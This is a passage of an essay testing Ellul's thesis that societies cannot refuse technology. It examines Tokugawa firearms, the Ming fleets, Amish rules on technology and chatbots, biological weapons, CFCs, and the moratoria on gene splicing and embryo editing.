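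The surviving counts of guns are hard to reconcile with the claim that Japan had given them up. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200.

Villagers needed guns because deer and boar ate their crops. Howell (2009) argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that for most of the Tokugawa period people regarded guns as farm tools, and used them to scare or kill animals but not in quarrels with each other. Villages kept track of the licences. Enomoto mentions one man who asked to keep his gun for another year and lost it to a neighbour because the village thought him selfish.

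The samurai did not despise guns. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, finds that firearms became ceremonial objects as well as tools, depending on who owned them. Warriors turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a gun salute.

Perrin's best evidence is the fall in gun production. In 1607 the shogunate required gunsmiths to work in the town of Nagahama and get its approval for their orders. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, reports that in 1673 the shogunate was ordering 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. At that rate, arming the 10,000 gunners of 1575 would have taken about 52 years. But these orders covered only one centre. Gunsmiths in Sakai, near Osaka, made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after the Japanese had supposedly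 begun to give them up, though production there fell steeply by 1700.

Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog lists a 250-year firearms ban, and Kelly counts it among the longest in his survey. Both should describe it as a licensing system instead.

### Peace or policy?

Historians still disagree about why gun production fell. lupusyonderboy quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman, who says guns went out of style because war had ended. Alexander Astroth replies that the shogunate deliberately stopped manufacture and innovation to keep guns from the regional lords.

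Both explanations are probably true, since the shogunate's controls helped to keep the peace that made guns less useful. The shogunate also held the lords' families hostage and limited their castles. But Astroth is right that peace did not remove all demand for guns. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up his own works, which operated until the nineteenth century.

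The shogunate kept guns for itself while making them harder for possible rivals to get, so its policy protected a monopoly and doesn't count as a refusal of firearms. A better candidate is the custom that governed protests. When villagers rose against their lord, usually to get their taxes reduced, they might fire guns as signals, but they did not shoot at his men, and he did not shoot at them. Guns would have been an efficient way to break up a protest, but Enomoto explains that lords held back partly because the shogunate restricted such shooting and partly because they feared losing their legitimacy. The great exception was the Shimabara and Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides used guns. Even there, a new lord soon returned the weapons his predecessor had confiscated.

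Japan also did not adopt most of the improvements Europeans made to guns after 1600. By 1643 the Dutch had shown the Japanese the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, but it never spread there. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) treats Japan and Europe as a kind of historical experiment, because both acquired gunpowder weapons and went through a military revolution in the sixteenth century. After that, European states kept fighting each other and improving their guns, while the Japanese largely stopped doing either. This suggests that competition between states drove the improvements, and that the growth Ellul describes can stop in a field when that competition stops.

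### What ended the arrangement

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty the following year. Watt says Japan's rulers realised they could not defend the country with medieval weapons. Their weapons were in fact outdated guns and cannon, which were just as inadequate against Perry's ships.

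Some Japanese had seen the danger earlier. In 1842, as Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War, the scholar Sakuma Shōzan criticised the coastal defences around Edo. By then the shogunate was short of money, and its gunsmiths had little experience of modern weapons. It had to encourage the lords to rearm, which it had tried to prevent for two centuries. In 1868 some of those lords, from Satsuma and Chōshū, led the forces that overthrew the shogunate.

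Japan had to adopt the methods of rivals who could harm it, as Ellul's argument about competition implies, but this took a very long time. In 1640 the Portuguese, whom the shogunate had expelled, sent an embassy from Macau to ask for trade to resume. The Japanese executed most of its members, and Portugal could do nothing about it. Japan's isolation was therefore safe only while foreigners were too weak or too distant to end it, and by 1853 they had steam warships that could do so.

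Besides outside competition, domestic fears weakened the understanding that guns were farm tools. Howell finds that villagers began to treat guns as weapons in the 1840s, before Perry arrived, because they were afraid of masterless samurai and other armed outsiders.

### Chinese fleets and ribbon looms

Ming China's ocean voyages are another favourite example. Between 1405 and 1433 the court sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. It then ended the voyages. Officials objected to the cost, and the Mongols were threatening the northern frontier. The fleets had brought back tribute and prestige but probably little profit, so ending them was more like cancelling the American supersonic airliner than giving up something valuable.

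Kelly's figure of three centuries for the Chinese ban is also doubtful. The dynasty fell in 1644, 211 years after the last voyage, and it had legalised some private overseas trade in 1567. The case is more interesting as an example of central authority, because one court could end long-distance voyages for a whole empire. In Europe, Columbus found a sponsor in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

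Early modern bans on labour-saving machines are better examples of refusal than Japan's guns or China's fleets. The ribbon loom worked, letting one person weave many ribbons at once, but rulers banned it to protect weavers' jobs and public order. Karl Marx recounts in *Capital* (1867) that several cities prohibited it and that Hamburg burned one in public. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, a later emperor, Charles VI, renewed the ban in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

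But the new looms spread in Basel, which was outside the emperor's control and became a centre of the ribbon trade. The German bans only delayed the looms' adoption, and meanwhile weavers who kept to the old looms had to compete with Basel's ribbons.

These bans fit Ellul's explanation fairly well, because he thought the disappearance of strong groups, including guilds, had opened the way for technique. France abolished its guilds in 1791. In England, Parliament banned gig mills, machines for raising the nap on woollen cloth, in 1551 and repealed the ban in 1809, after cloth workers had tried to enforce it. But the repeal was a political decision, won by manufacturers who had more influence than the workers who wanted to keep the ban. Dekeyser's point that states changed sides between the age of the guilds and that of the Luddites suggests that technique depended on help from governments,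 which could have decided otherwise.

### What a modern state could reproduce

Isolation, central authority and slow invention all helped earlier rulers to restrain technique, but a modern state could not reproduce all of them.

Isolation would be the hardest to copy. A country that cut itself off as Japan did would give up most of its trade, and it might still fail to restrain anything. North Korea is one of the most closed countries, yet it has built nuclear weapons because it fears its enemies. Isolation worked for Japan because it kept rivals away. States can get part of the same effect for a single technology through treaties in which their rivals give it up too.

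Central authority is much easier to achieve today, since modern governments have far more of it than the shogunate did. The shogunate ordered that guns around Edo be licensed in 1661 and had to repeat the order in 1675. Inspectors were still finding hidden guns in the nineteenth century.

Japan did disarm its civilians, but in the twentieth century. Enomoto traces Japan's strict gun laws to the American-led occupation after the Second World War. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected 384,212 hunting rifles, 11,916 handguns and 897,786 swords, along with large numbers of military weapons. An ordinance that June banned most civilian ownership, and Japan kept the restrictions after the occupation ended in 1952. The army and police still have guns, so the law too limits who may use a technology rather than abolishing it. But the restrictions have lasted 80 years in one of the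 world's most technically advanced countries, and they are much stricter than anything the Tokugawa achieved. Ellul could say that police registers are themselves a technique, but villages already kept records of gun licences under the shogunate.

Ellul's contrast between the two periods is strongest on the slow pace of pre-modern invention. A country that refuses a technology falls behind at a rate that depends on how fast others improve it. If foreign weapons improve by 0.2 per cent a year, after 250 years they will be about 65 per cent better than the ones the country kept. At 5 per cent a year, they will gain the same lead in just over ten years. A modern state cannot slow down the rest of the world by itself, so where rivals can use a technology against it, it will have much less time than the Tokugawa had before it must give in or persuade them to stop as well.

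Slow invention therefore helps explain why early refusals could last so long, but it does not explain why people chose them or show that modern people have lost the ability to choose. The Tokugawa controls were also a poor example of the personal freedom that Ellul saw in the earlier world, since the government imposed them and threatened severe punishment for misusing guns. Austria's refusal of nuclear power was more clearly a choice, and it came two centuries after Ellul thought such choices had ended.

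Ellul's claim mostly sets the early cases aside if it divides societies by date. It explains more if we apply his conditions regardless of date. Restraint should then be possible wherever taboos and strong groups survive and outside competition does little harm, which would include a modern community such as the Amish.

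## How the Amish decide which technologies to adopt

The Amish use some modern technology, though many outsiders believe they reject it. Many Amish farmers spray herbicides and plant genetically modified seed, which several European governments forbid. Tenner (2005) adds in *Plain Technology* that the Amish go to modern doctors and make many of their black buggies out of fibreglass.

The Amish are Christians who baptise adults instead of infants and trace their church to Jakob Ammann, a reformer of the 1690s in Switzerland and then Alsace. *Technology*, a guide from the Young Center, a research institute at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, explains that they reject television, radio and personal computers outright, but use most other technology selectively or alter it to suit them. They limit technology because they fear it would otherwise absorb them into the society around them, not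 because they consider it evil.

### How a church district makes its rules

Each Amish church district, a congregation of about 20 to 40 households, has its own Ordnung, a largely unwritten set of rules that covers clothing and leisure as well as technology. No national body sets these rules. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), describes how a district changes them. Members review the Ordnung twice a year, before each communion service. They mostly reaffirm old customs, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. People have more room to experiment with a new device, because no custom covers it yet. Even an old rule can be vague; for example, a district may reaffirm its ban on telephones in the home without saying how far from the house a telephone has to be.

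Members often try a device before the church has ruled on it. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, leaders may permit it for a time, or wait to see how it affects a neighbouring district. After some months or years the church accepts the device or asks people to give it up.

Nolt says that a bishop cannot decide for the church, although Tenner writes as if the bishop made the final decision. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, but only men can be leaders. The bishop's power lies in controlling the agenda, since he can put off a vote or ignore a device that is spreading. This power has limits, as in a dispute over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s, which Ems (2014) recounts in *Amish Workarounds*. Most members wanted the refrigerators but some leaders did not, and many churches accepted them. One conservative bishop lost his position,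 and a small group left for southern Michigan to live more strictly.

The Amish judge a technology mainly by its effect on the community. In a talk reproduced in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference*, an Amishman from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, described the Ordnung as a way to decide whether a product would strengthen or weaken morality and communal life. Nolt finds that the Amish care much less than most Americans about efficiency, though those who run businesses cannot ignore it.

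### Telephones, cars, electricity and tractors

Gossip over the telephone caused a series of quarrels among Amish households in Lancaster County, and in 1910 they had the service disconnected. The church had concluded that people on the telephone miss the silences, dress and body language that give words their meaning. But telephones were useful at times, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands beside an outdoor telephone.

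Cars threaten the community because they let its members scatter. If a buggy covers 8 miles in an hour and a car covers 48, the car brings 36 times as much land within an hour's drive. Families could then live, work and shop far from their church and from each other. One Amish publication says the car is "hardly wrong in itself" but that its free use would lead people where they do not want to go. Most districts therefore let members hire a driver but not own a car. A member can still make a long journey, but has to find a driver and pay for the trip, which discourages casual outings. Nolt argues that the distinction between using and owning is consistent, because the churches' main worry is that technology makes individuals independent of one another.

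The rule on electricity has a similar purpose. A house with sockets in every room is ready for any appliance, so the family has in effect agreed to new devices before considering them. Amish families prefer to decide first whether they want something and then find a way to power it, such as batteries for clocks or propane for refrigerators. Many churches let shops use inverters, which turn 12-volt battery current into the 110 volts that an ordinary cash register needs, so the objection is not to the voltage. Batteries, diesel generators and solar panels also keep a household independent of the power company. When freezing rain shut down Quebec's grid in 1998, Amish farmers just across the border in New York were hardly affected.

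Some Amish farmers keep a tractor at the barn and use its engine to drive other machines, but work their fields with horses. An Amish bishop told Nolt that people are bound to human limits, and that a farmer has to stop when the horse gets tired. A tractor in the field would also let one family farm much more land without its neighbours' help, and a farmer who drove it on the road would be close to having a car. The ban on tractors in the field has encouraged invention. Tenner describes an Amish plough with a wheel that charges a hydraulic cylinder as the horses pull, so the farmer can lift the blade with little effort.

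### Growing numbers and fewer farmers

According to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), North America had an estimated 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, in 3,285 districts. That was 10,245 more than a year earlier and 32 per cent more than in 2017. The centre says the population doubles about every 20 years, but its figures since 2017 imply 22 years, and last year's growth of 2.5 per cent would imply 28 if it continued.

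Few outsiders join, so this growth comes almost entirely from large families. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. At five children per couple and 85 per cent staying, 4.25 members replace every two. With families of that size, and ignoring early deaths and people who never marry, the population would shrink only if fewer than 40 per cent stayed.

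Young people choose whether to accept baptism, and some try cars and computers first. But Amish schooling ends after the eighth grade, at about 14, which makes it harder to start a career elsewhere. Anyone who leaves after baptism may also be shunned by family and friends. The retention rate of 85 per cent therefore probably overstates how many would choose this life if leaving were easy.

Information about Amish incomes is patchy. SARE's *Integrating Quality of Life, Economic, and Environmental Issues*, a farm research project from the 1990s, found that three Amish farms in Holmes County, Ohio, kept 54 per cent of their gross income as cash profit, while four non-Amish dairy farms kept 17 per cent. A higher percentage need not mean more money. A farm that kept 54 per cent of 60,000 dollars in sales would earn about 32,000 dollars, while one that kept 17 per cent of 300,000 dollars would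 earn 51,000. Seven farms are also too few to generalise from, and cash profit does not count the family's unpaid work.

Most Amish men in the largest settlements no longer farm. Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community* reports that 71 per cent of men in the Holmes County settlement were farmers or farm labourers in 1965. It gives more recent shares of 41 per cent in Lancaster County, about 15 per cent in Elkhart-LaGrange, Indiana, and 5.5 per cent in Geauga County, Ohio. Large families have run short of land, and many men now build houses, make furniture or run shops.

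*Amish Economic Transformations* (Moledina, McConnell and colleagues, 2014) mapped income and land in one mostly Amish part of Holmes County and found signs of growing inequality, but said the effects of the move into business were poorly understood. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* reports that across the whole county, the average household income of 27-year-olds from poorer homes rose from about $36,000 to $45,000 between 2005 and 2019, after inflation. This was the largest relative rise in any American county, but the figure includes non-Amish people.

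### Staying in business without a smartphone

Business has made the limits harder to keep. Lindsay Ems, who studies media and communication, visited northern Indiana in 2011 and 2012 and interviewed five Amish church leaders who had eight businesses between them. Four of the five carried a cell phone, at least when they travelled for work. One of them, whom she calls Amos, told her that customers who could not reach him would go elsewhere.

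Amos and his five co-owners lost 200,000 dollars in their shop because they could not track stock and priced goods too low. They then installed a computer with internet access disabled. Amos's partners were relieved when he suggested it, though the owners doubted whether it was the right religious choice. They also considered bringing in a non-Amish majority owner who understood the technology. Nolt explains that a company in which outsiders hold 51 per cent may operate well outside the Ordnung, because the Amish partner has given up control. Other owners paid or asked non-Amish people to build their websites, do their online banking and advertise for them.

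Amos said he valued the inconvenience of such arrangements, which can look like evasion, because it made it harder to use a technology in ways he should not. Ems's later essay *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, based on about 30 interviews, describes devices designed to be inconvenient. The "black-box phone" connects an ordinary desk telephone to the cellular network and runs from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A building crew can share it, but it is awkward to carry, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it cannot send texts or open a web page. A service called PcFreeMail lets a furniture maker exchange emails with customers through his fax machine.

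Some churches have used similar devices to tighten their rules. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had given up their cell phones in return for permission to use cordless telephones on a wireless network.

Ems also met many people who owned a cell phone although their church forbade it, and one minister who had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as freedom to adapt, not hypocrisy. That interpretation is generous, since a rule that many members openly break is no longer much of a refusal. Other people keep the rules even when they want the forbidden technology. An Amish deli owner in Lancaster County told Michigan Public (2013) that he would "really love" to have the accounting program QuickBooks, but he did his books with paper and pencil.

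### Chatbots by flip phone

New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) reports on a few families in Holmes County who use chatbots, mainly at work. Their church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and filtered internet access. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how one man, Lewis Wengerd, had to research an excavating machine for his employer and had no computer nearby, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone.

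The magazine's headline exaggerates how common this is. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. That would be under 5 per cent, or fewer than 2,000 of the settlement's about 40,000 people. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots. The gap is partly because the settlement's total includes children. Not every non-user is refusing as part of a group, since 83 per cent of the Americans who never use chatbots gave lack of interest as a reason.

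Amish churches have mostly made rules about devices, such as a ban on smartphones. This is a weakness in their procedure, because members can reach a chatbot by calling from a telephone that their church has already approved. Ems suggested in 2014 that such rules worked best for devices with few functions and might need revision as devices became more versatile.

Competition is also pushing business owners towards AI. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Dupré quotes Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metalworking firm, as saying that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I’d have to shut my doors". Tenner wrote in 2005 that bishops usually kept Amish shops to ten workers or fewer, so the size of Wengerd's firm suggests that practice has changed or varies locally. The boundary between work and home still matters to these families. Ian's 19-year-old cousin John told the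 magazine he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because he had no access to one at home.

### Dependence and loosening limits

The Amish way of life depends on neighbours who don't share it. The Amish need hospitals, customers, telephone networks and drivers, and no church district supplies these for itself. If their neighbours also refused to own cars, the Amish could not hire rides from them.

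The Amish also depend on the state for protection. They are pacifists living in a country with a modern army, so they do not have to match a rival's weapons. Distance once gave Tokugawa Japan similar protection. Some Amish also need outside help against abuse within their communities. WPXI's *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders* reports that Amish women in Ohio have accused church leaders of covering up sexual abuse and domestic violence, and that police are urging bishops to report suspected cases. The deference that helps a church keep its rules can also make it harder for victims to get protection.

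Governments also have to tolerate the Amish way of life. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But officials can make refusal difficult without intending to. Lawyers for two Amish congregations in Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, say that the county moved its building permits online during the covid pandemic and for a long time offered no alternative. According to CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit*, the county now accepts paper forms for an extra $50, and one man went to jail over a house he had built and lived in for about five years. This account comes from the lawyers, and the county declined to comment on the continuing case.

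The Amish have still refused some technologies despite this dependence, just as Austria gave up its nuclear plant at Zwentendorf even though it trades electricity with countries that have reactors. The dependence is much stronger evidence against the idea that a whole country could live by Amish rules.

The loosening of those rules is a more serious objection. Nolt observes that the rules are strictest in schools, which often have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes come next, and the rules relax further in barns and shops and on distant building sites. They are therefore weakest where the Amish compete with outsiders, as we would expect from Ellul's argument that declining a method puts people at a disadvantage.

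Scholars disagree about whether the limits at home will last. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* recounts that the psychologist Charles Jantzi asked in 2017 whether social media might be a "fatal error" for the Amish. Ems is more hopeful. Nolt (2023), reviewing Ems's book *Virtually Amish*, recommends following the same communities over time. Without such a study, nobody can say whether today's workarounds are a stable compromise or a stage on the way to ordinary smartphone use.

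### The four refusals and the six tests

| Test | Owning cars | Grid electricity | Telephones in the home | Tractors in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Advantage | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes on labour, uncertain on profit |
| Deliberation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Non-technical grounds | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
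| Duration | In force for about a century | In force for about a century | Since 1910 in Lancaster County, but weakening | In force for about a century |
| No substitution | Partly passes | Mostly fails | Partly passes | Partly passes |

Practice varies, so the table describes the more typical districts. The ban on grid electricity is the weakest example of refusal because batteries, generators, propane and solar panels now provide much of what the grid would. The Amish have also steadily moved their telephones closer to the house. But in 1910, the Amish of Lancaster County decided to give up telephones they were already using. This is only mild evidence against Ellul's view that such reversals fail when people's livelihoods depend on the technique, since few Amish relied on the telephone for their living at the time.

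The ban on owning cars is the strongest of the four. The Amish clearly recognise the car's advantage, since they pay other people to drive them. Hired drivers make long journeys possible but are a poor replacement for owning a car, and members accept the loss for the sake of the community. "Not using cars is a way of keeping us together," an Amish worker said in an interview that Amish America's *NYT* reproduces. The ban on television allows even less substitution, because there is no equivalent to hiring a driver, but it is hard to measure what a family loses by going without one.

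### Can an enclave be a counterexample?

The Amish make up only about 0.1 per cent of the population of the United States and Canada, but they refuse technologies as a group, so Ellul's exemption for a few anti-technological individuals does not cover them. Ellul also could not place them outside the technical system, as he did with some countries, because they depend on the wider society. They sell furniture to the public, go to modern hospitals and consult chatbots about excavators, yet they turn down efficient methods that their neighbours use.

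The car ban therefore shows that automatism doesn't hold for everyone in a modern society, though most people may still adopt the most efficient method without much thought.

The Amish example does not weaken Ellul's law of irreversibility or his claim that technique augments itself. The Amish do not slow the growth of technique around them, and their workshops add to it slightly with new ploughs and compressed-air tools. If their population kept growing at the rate it has since 2017, there would be about 9 million Amish in a century, less than 3 per cent of the current US population. *The Amish approach to AI* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who asks whether writers and scholars can slow AI and whether people could have an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from it. The Amish are a good model for that conversation, but they have no experience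 of slowing a technology that other people want.

A country would also find it hard to copy the way the Amish settle disagreements. Members who lose an argument about technology can move to a stricter or more permissive district, or found a new one. The Young Center counted 43 new settlements in the past year and lists church conflicts among the reasons for starting them. This keeps most districts fairly united, and it works because one district's choice does little harm to the next. But people who fear another country's weapons cannot escape them by moving, so they need that country to refuse the weapons too.

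## Refusals kept by treaty or professional rule

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He risked giving a rival a military advantage, a danger no Amish church faces when it bans cars. Scientists and manufacturers face a milder version of this risk, because a laboratory or company that holds back may lose a discovery or a market to one that doesn't. If Ellul was right that people who decline a method lose to those who use it, refusals among rivals should collapse first, especially where nobody can see who is cheating.

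### Why the United States gave up germ warfare

The American biological weapons programme began during the Second World War and had a working arsenal by the 1960s. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah after a test of nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and the accident helped turn the public against the biological programme. The following year Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, according to the summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of germ warfare, but Nixon overruled them. He limited research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

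Many people explain the decision by saying that the weapons were nearly useless. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying that he would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

This explains why the sacrifice was small, but it does not fully explain the decision. In the same decision, which the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* reproduces, Nixon kept chemical weapons in order to "provide a retaliatory capability if deterrence fails". Nuclear weapons could have deterred a chemical attack too, so having another deterrent was not enough to make him give up a weapon. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it went on to expand its biological programme. The two governments knew much the same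 science and came to opposite conclusions about its military value.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, feared that biological weapons might become both powerful and cheap, which would help poorer countries threaten the United States. He argued, almost the reverse of the usual explanation, that an American programme would show those countries how to make them. Nixon's decision was a political judgement rather than a technical result, because nobody could measure how other governments would respond to an American renunciation. Ellul could still call Meselson's argument a strategic calculation, and it partly was.

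### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids its members, now nearly 190 states, to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the suspect or its ally may have a veto. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching violators.

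By then the Soviet Union was known to have cheated on a huge scale. It had helped to draft the convention, then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Meselson thought this plausible until he investigated in the city in the 1990s. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

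Without inspections, the United States could not prove its own compliance either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons. One side can therefore secretly violate a treaty because it wrongly believes the other is violating it.

A single person can also break the ban. The National Security Archive (2001) published declassified documents on Nixon's decision during the anthrax letter attacks that killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory for defence against biological weapons, though he died before prosecutors could charge him.

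Compliance with the convention has been imperfect, and the American government believes that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes. The American renunciation has been firmer, lasting about 57 years. The United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal when it learned of the Soviet programme. According to the argument from competition, it should have resumed its own programme or lost to its rival. It did neither, because a Soviet germ attack would still have risked nuclear retaliation.

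### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have kept the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals much better, but they had substitutes for them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, did not burn and were hardly poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to end it completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

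DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The phase-out depended heavily on such substitutes, and governments exempted some uses that still lacked them. Drug companies, for example, could go on using CFCs in asthma inhalers until other propellants were ready. American patients had to give up the cheap CFC version of the most common inhaler only at the end of 2008, and many then paid more for its replacement. One group of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, spares the ozone layer but warms the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. This fits Ellul's view that one technical solution creates the need for another.

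The protocol is therefore an example of replacement rather than refusal. It still counts a little against automatism, because the users of CFCs had no reason of their own to stop. Governments set the limits before industry had finished developing the substitutes, and those limits created the market for the substitutes.

Any country with a chemical industry could break the ban, and some factories did. But CFCs mix into the air, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The scientists could detect the emissions without entering a factory, whereas an inspector looking for biological weapons would need permission to go inside.

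The treaty also made competition a reason to join. It restricts trade in the chemicals between members and non-members, so a country that stayed outside risked losing markets and supplies. Rich countries paid much of the cost of conversion in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the controls have been in force since 1989.

### The pause on gene splicing

In 1974 biologists paused some of their experiments without a treaty, in the only research moratorium Winner knew of. They had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread disease. In a letter published that July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the kinds of experiment that the group thought most hazardous. No one is known to have violated the pause.

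In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions where the suspected danger was greater, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

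Hundreds of laboratories could have broken the pause. Colleagues would have noticed any attempt to publish the results, but nobody inspected unpublished work. The pause was probably easy to keep because it was short and its organisers included many of the field's leaders. Rules were harder to keep once laboratories were competing. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were trying to isolate the rat insulin gene before their rivals, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. They destroyed the material and repeated the experiment, and the public learned of the breach from a journalist.

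The pause associated with Asilomar, which is often cited as a model of scientific restraint, lasted only about seven months and was always meant to be temporary.

### Edited embryos

Governments began to forbid heritable changes to human genes long before anyone could make them reliably. A European treaty banned them in 1997, 15 years before scientists developed CRISPR into an editing tool. An edit made in an early embryo can reach every cell of the body, including the eggs or sperm, so the person may pass it on.

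In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child from an edited embryo was born later. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors could already reliably prevent the father from passing on his infection. A Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, and he spent three years in prison. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He has returned to gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

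Japan passed a law on 17 July 2026 that imposes criminal penalties from July 2027 for implanting edited embryos but still permits basic research, according to UA.News (2026). In the United States, Congress has barred regulators since 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban is a clause in spending laws that Congress must renew every year, so it could lapse if Congress left the clause out.

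On 27 May 2025, three organisations of researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a longer commitment, a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their members mostly develop treatments that don't cause heritable changes, and a scandal over children harmed by germline editing could hurt that business too. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. The three organisations repeated it that November in response to companies that claimed the technology was ready (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

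At least two American companies are still working on editing human embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics in New York tests gene editors on cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Preventive, in San Francisco, is doing similar work. Both companies' laboratory experiments are legal. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, hopes to change opinion about using edited embryos to have children.

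How much harm the moratorium does depends on how well couples can manage without editing. Clinics can already test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and implant only the healthy ones. If each embryo has an even chance of carrying a disease, the chance that all eight of a couple's embryos carry it is 1 in 256. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* describes a Californian couple who got eight usable embryos from three rounds of treatment. Three were free of the father's nerve disease, which may be too few for the three or four children the couple wanted. Editing would make more difference to the very rare couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, calls the people it would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction".

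The technique is not ready in any case. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes an experiment in which scientists changed every copy of the target gene in some human embryos. They also found unintended changes, and cells within the same embryo sometimes carried different changes.

Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, defend the moratorium on the grounds that embryo editing is not medically needed, has not been proven safe, and raises unsettled questions of ethics and governance. Better results could remove the safety objection and weaken the objection about medical need. Only the questions of ethics and governance would give people a reason to refuse a safe and useful technique, and the moratorium's supporters have not said whether they would refuse one.

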